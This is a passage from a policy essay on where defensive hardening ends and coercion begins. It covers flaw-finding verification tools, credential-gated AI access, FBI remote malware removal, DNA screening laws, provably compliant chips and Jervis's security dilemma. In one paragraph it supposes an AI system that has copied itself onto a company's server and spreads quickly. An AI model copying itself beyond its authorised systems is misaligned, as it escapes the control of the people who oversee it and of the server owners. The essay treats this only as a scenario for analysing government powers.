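A government that raided a laboratory to stop it making mirror bacteria would be using coercion to defend people, most of whom would probably be grateful. Other measures mix defence and coercion less obviously. A firewall is easy to tell apart from an attack on a rival's data centre, but police repairs to a stranger's computer, laws that make companies vet their customers, and chips that run only approved programs fall somewhere between them.

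### Finding flaws for both sides

A program that finds flaws in a bank's software works equally well for the bank and for a thief. A proof that software has no memory flaws is useless to a thief, but verification tools also show where a proof fails. In his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple wanted them to return counterexamples, specific cases where a system breaks its specification. For a proof of memory safety, a counterexample could be an input that corrupts the memory, which is what an attacker looks for. Anyone who ran such a tool on somebody else's unverified program could collect ways to attack it.

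Dalrymple would have let researchers develop the modelling language and the proof checker in public but kept the machine-learning work secret, to limit the misuse he had warned of. The institution doing the secret work would have withheld even most of its concrete ideas for algorithms, and would usually have kept inventions as trade secrets instead of patenting them. ARIA has since cancelled the machine-learning work. Commercial models now do much of the searching, so the companies that own them decide who may use them to search.

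*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes sorting a model's answers into risk categories, such as advanced virology, and releasing an answer only to users whose verified credentials match its category. A system that looks only at the content of a request will refuse some honest people and help some dishonest ones, because both may ask for the same thing.

Even a good check on who can use an AI to find security flaws would turn away many defenders. Suppose 100,000 people ask for this help, and 100 of them are criminals. A check that stops 99% of the criminals and wrongly rejects 5% of everyone else would let one criminal through and refuse about 5,000 defenders. These would probably include small firms with no security staff and organisations in countries the AI company doesn't trust. They would need another company's permission to defend themselves as well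 as their competitors can, even though nobody has forced them to do anything.

### Repairing computers without asking

In April 2021 the FBI deleted malicious code from hundreds of privately owned email servers in the United States before telling the owners. Hackers had used unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email program for organisations, to install web shells, which let an outsider control a server over the internet. Microsoft attributed the first attacks to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Other hackers began using the flaws when Microsoft announced them on 2 March.

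Owners removed thousands of web shells, but hundreds remained at the end of the month. In an affidavit attached to the Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021), an FBI agent argued that most of the remaining victims were unlikely to remove theirs. The shells had unique names and locations, which made them hard to find, and some victims lacked the skill to remove them.

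The agent applied for a search warrant under Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. This rule lets a judge authorise remote searches of computers outside the judge's district if the computers are in at least five districts and somebody has damaged them without authorisation. The application treated the web shells as evidence and instruments of a crime. Agents would enter each shell's password, copy the shell, and send a command through it to make the server delete the shell.

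The warrant listed the location of every shell. It did not allow agents to copy anything else or change how the servers worked. The FBI had tested the command on its own server, where it affected no other files, and had briefed an outside expert. It asked for 14 days to do the work and permission to delay telling the owners by up to 30 days, in case a warning reached the hackers. Afterwards it set out to email the owners it could identify and ask internet providers to pass the message to the others.

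The Justice Department (2021) announced that the FBI's operation had removed one group's remaining shells but had not repaired the flaws in Exchange or looked for other malware. An owner who did nothing could be hacked again. Just Security's *We're From the Government, We're Here to Help* describes removing the malware first and telling owners later as "almost unprecedented". Earlier operations had typically seized the hackers' own control servers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Takes Novel Action to Remove State-Sponsored Hacking Group's Malicious Code*, whereas this one entered the victims' systems.

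In April 2026 the FBI went further and changed the settings on people's routers. Russian military intelligence had altered the setting that controls where a router looks up internet addresses, which let it send selected users to fake login pages. The FBI got in the same way and restored a legitimate setting, again without telling owners beforehand, according to iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies*. Owners could undo the change by resetting the router. In the Justice Department's announcement, an FBI official called this an operation to "harden" the routers.

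These operations hardly seem oppressive, since almost any owner would want a spy's program removed, and a firefighter doesn't wait for permission to enter an empty burning house. But consent is harder to presume for more ambitious repairs. Patching Exchange would have protected the owners much better than deleting the shells did, but patches sometimes break other software that a business relies on, so some owners might have refused. Verified AI could weaken that objection by proving that a repair changes nothing else, but it would also make it easier for a government to stop asking owners for permission.

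Suppose an AI system has copied itself onto a company's server. Deleting the copy is hardening if the company is a victim, but the same command is coercive prevention if the company is running the AI on purpose. The provision used in 2021 distinguishes these cases because it covers only computers that someone has damaged without authorisation.

The warrant also covered only servers in the United States, although hackers may have broken into the servers of at least 60,000 Microsoft customers around the world. A government that cleaned foreign servers without permission would itself be hacking them. An AI that spread quickly would make both limits harder to keep. The FBI applied for its warrant 38 days after Microsoft's announcement, but a government facing such an AI might want standing permission to act within minutes, which would leave a judge little to examine.

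### Protection that needs everyone to comply

A water company's firewall works whatever other water companies do, but a DNA supplier's screening depends on other suppliers, because a buyer it refuses can try another. If 19 of 20 suppliers screen perfectly, a patient attacker will buy from the twentieth. Voluntary screening therefore protects people much less than voluntary firewalls do, and its supporters have a good reason to want a law requiring it.

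In January 2026, American companies could sell synthetic DNA without screening orders for dangerous sequences, according to *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), a brief from the advocacy group ARI. That month Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening of both orders and customers, as Bergeson and Hutton (2026) explain in *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Suppliers would undergo audits and help detect buyers who split a dangerous sequence between several companies. A company that broke the rules could pay up to $750,000, and an individual up to $500,000, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*.

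Some of the companies facing these rules want them. Senator Tom Cotton's office lists the suppliers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies among the bill's supporters, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) points out that many leading firms already meet such standards. These firms may also want careless competitors to bear the same costs. The rules would mainly compel suppliers who would rather not screen, and customers, who would have to prove who they are.

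Such a rule also has to keep spreading to work. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion article in The Scientist, credits California for proposing its own screening law but warns that buyers could easily get around a patchwork of state rules. They could also get around national rules if a foreign supplier would mail them the DNA. The government would then have to search the mail or pressure the supplier's country, much as a treaty coalition would have to deal with a holdout.

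In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose a much tighter chokepoint, which they call provably compliant hardware. Their examples include a lock that opens only for the correct key and a GPU that runs a program only if it comes with a proof that the program meets a specification suited to its risk. They want a global industry standard for such hardware, starting with the systems that could do the most harm, such as nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories. A laboratory that fits one of these locks to its own door is taking a purely defensive measure.

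If every chip on sale works this way, however, the buyer's consent means little. Tegmark and Omohundro expect compliance because a violation would be "provably physically impossible", rather than because people would fear a court. Ordinary laws leave room for disobedience, so a driver can break the speed limit to get a dying passenger to hospital and explain it to a judge later. A chip that makes the violation impossible removes that option, so the people who write its specification have to anticipate every justified exception.

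This would be much better than sabotage, because it destroys nothing and can treat every buyer alike. But whoever can change the rules gains lasting power over what everyone else may run. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves suggest using control of the sector to limit how fast the most advanced AI progresses, and Buterin's weekly signatures would give three international bodies a cruder form of this power. A new standard also would not affect chips that people already own, unless governments confiscated them.

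### When a shield threatens other countries

A country can also frighten others without restricting anybody. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes how many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Window bars alarm only burglars, but when Britain kept a navy large enough to protect its shipping, every country with a coast or colonies had reason to worry, whatever Britain intended.

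How severe the security dilemma is depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and on whether other states can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other:

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence looks like attack** | Doubly dangerous | The dilemma remains, but all may find enough security |
| **Defence looks different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible, with some warning | Doubly stable |

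Jervis defines a purely defensive weapon as one that can keep an enemy out but cannot enter the enemy's territory. Forts are the clearest example because they can't move. But even forts can help an aggressor. According to Churchill, the German foreign minister said in 1936 that central European countries would change their foreign policies once German fortifications made it impossible for France to enter Germany.

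Nuclear weapons reverse the usual distinction between defensive and coercive measures. Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and one builds a shield over its cities that stops 90% of incoming warheads. Against a full attack the shield is nearly useless, because 100 warheads get through. But if its owner attacks first and destroys 95% of the other side's warheads, only 50 remain to retaliate with, and five get through the shield. So the shield is most useful to a country that starts the war. A shield over missile silos has the opposite effect, because it preserves the ability to retaliate but leaves its owner's cities exposed.

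The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty was partly meant to prevent this situation. Jervis writes that the same aim explains why some supporters of arms control opposed defending cities but favoured defending missile fields.

If only one state became immune to cyberattack, it would pose a similar threat. Suppose two countries can each black out the other's cities by hacking, and neither does because the other would retaliate. One of them then installs verified software everywhere. In a dispute over fishing rights, it can now threaten the other's power supply, and the other can't make the same threat back. Jervis warns that a state that is invulnerable because it is stronger than others can use its security to exploit them, and that they respond by arming.

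But cyber immunity, unlike missile defence, may be possible for every country. Neither superpower could protect its cities from the other's missiles, so the stable arrangement was for both to remain exposed. If proofs can secure software on a large scale, all countries could become hard to hack instead. Jervis argues that states find it easier to cooperate when they can survive being cheated. The danger comes from one country hardening far ahead of the rest, and the obvious remedy is to share the software. Hardening the systems that control nuclear weapons is less alarming, even when one country does it alone, because it protects the ability to retaliate, as a missile shield over silos does.

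Countries would still need to distinguish defence from attack. They can inspect a published firewall, but a list of flaws in foreign software is small enough to hide on a memory stick. Dalrymple suggested that rivals might check each other's AI using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A state could use one to show that its firewall only filters messages, while keeping the code secret. Dickson's doubt about whether a machine matches its proof applies here too, and Ammann lists this problem among those still unsolved. The proof would also cover only the firewall, so the state could still have hackers.

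Partial hardening might make matters worse for a time. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argues that states suffer most when attack has a moderate advantage. A large advantage makes war likely, but the wars tend to be quick and relatively small. With a moderate advantage, states must spend heavily to deter attack, and wars are longer and more destructive. The evidence concerns armies, from ancient China to the World Wars, and may not apply to computer networks, but it is a reason not to assume that the benefits of hardening grow in proportion to how much has been done.

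### From sharing to disarmament

The table puts these measures roughly in order, from voluntary sharing to forcible disarmament.

| Measure | Consent of those affected | Compulsion | Exclusive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish verified software | Users choose it | None | Little |
| Give flaw-finding AI only to approved defenders | Those left out have no say | None | Yes, until others catch up |
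| Harden one's own bloc in secret | Outsiders have no say | None against outsiders | Possibly large |
| Delete malware from victims' computers under a warrant | Presumed but not sought | Slight | Little |
| Make DNA suppliers screen orders | Through the legislature | Fines | Little |
| Sell only chips that run approved programs | Buyers have no alternative | Built into the chip | Large, for whoever sets the rules |
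| Enforce a treaty against a signatory | Given in advance | Sanctions, perhaps force | Depends on who runs the treaty |
| Sabotage a foreign AI project | None | Force | Large |
| Disarm other states and stop them rearming | None | Continuing force | Nearly complete |

Consent, compulsion and exclusive advantage don't change together, so no single point on the scale separates hardening from coercion. A company that gives its tools only to approved defenders creates an exclusive advantage without compelling anyone. The FBI's clean-up used compulsion but gave the FBI hardly any advantage over the owners. Someone who asked only whether a plan uses compulsion would approve of a bloc that hardens itself in secret and object to fining a careless DNA supplier, even though the bloc's neighbours may have far more to fear than the supplier. The five objectionable features of a forcible shutdown therefore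 need separate answers.

A measure can also become harsher after people have accepted it. A chip standard that begins in missile bases may spread to every data centre, and a list of approved defenders may turn into a list of political allies. The FBI requested 14 days, and governments could take a similar precaution by making the rules for chips and access lists expire unless a legislature renewed them.

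### Law at home and force abroad

Supporters of hardening can reply that ordinary law also compels people. Cities require landlords to fit fire doors, for example, and this isn't considered a pivotal act. So compulsion alone can't be what is wrong with coercive prevention. It matters much more whether those using compulsion are accountable to the people they compel.

In 2021 the FBI needed a judge's approval and had to keep to a list of servers. The Justice Department then published much of the paperwork, and voters who disliked the operation could press Congress to change the law. A DNA supplier can likewise lobby against the screening bill, and could challenge a fine in court. These protections are imperfect. The owners of the servers had no chance to object before the FBI acted, and a government without independent courts could delete a newspaper's files and call them malware. But the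 protections are much better than nothing, and a foreign laboratory would usually have none of them if another government sabotaged it.

The same rule can therefore be ordinary law at home and coercion abroad. If Congress banned American companies from training AI systems above a certain size, the companies would have to comply, but Americans could campaign and vote to change the law. Foreigners whose data centre the United States disabled to enforce the same limit could do neither. The chip standard is harder to classify. American law could determine what a hospital in Kenya may run on its computers, although Kenyans can't vote in American elections.

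Governments have blurred the line between defence and coercion before. Jervis describes how the Austrian statesman Metternich justified supervising the Italian states in the early nineteenth century. Metternich argued that every state was sovereign in its internal affairs, but that a mistake in one could disturb its neighbours, so the great powers had a duty to prevent such mistakes. The argument for disabling a foreign AI project is much the same. British leaders rejected Metternich's doctrine, and Jervis attributes the disagreement to geography. Austria had strong neighbours and feared that revolutions would spread to it, so waiting was dangerous, whereas the sea protected Britain well enough that it could wait until a threat was clear.

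Hardening could give more countries Britain's advantage. A state whose power grid and hospitals can survive a neighbour's mistakes has less reason to police that neighbour, so good defences should reduce the demand for coercion as well as the damage from attacks. But this works only for mistakes a country can survive. If governments believed that a foreign project was about to build an AI that could kill everyone, then even with strong defences they would all be in Austria's position.
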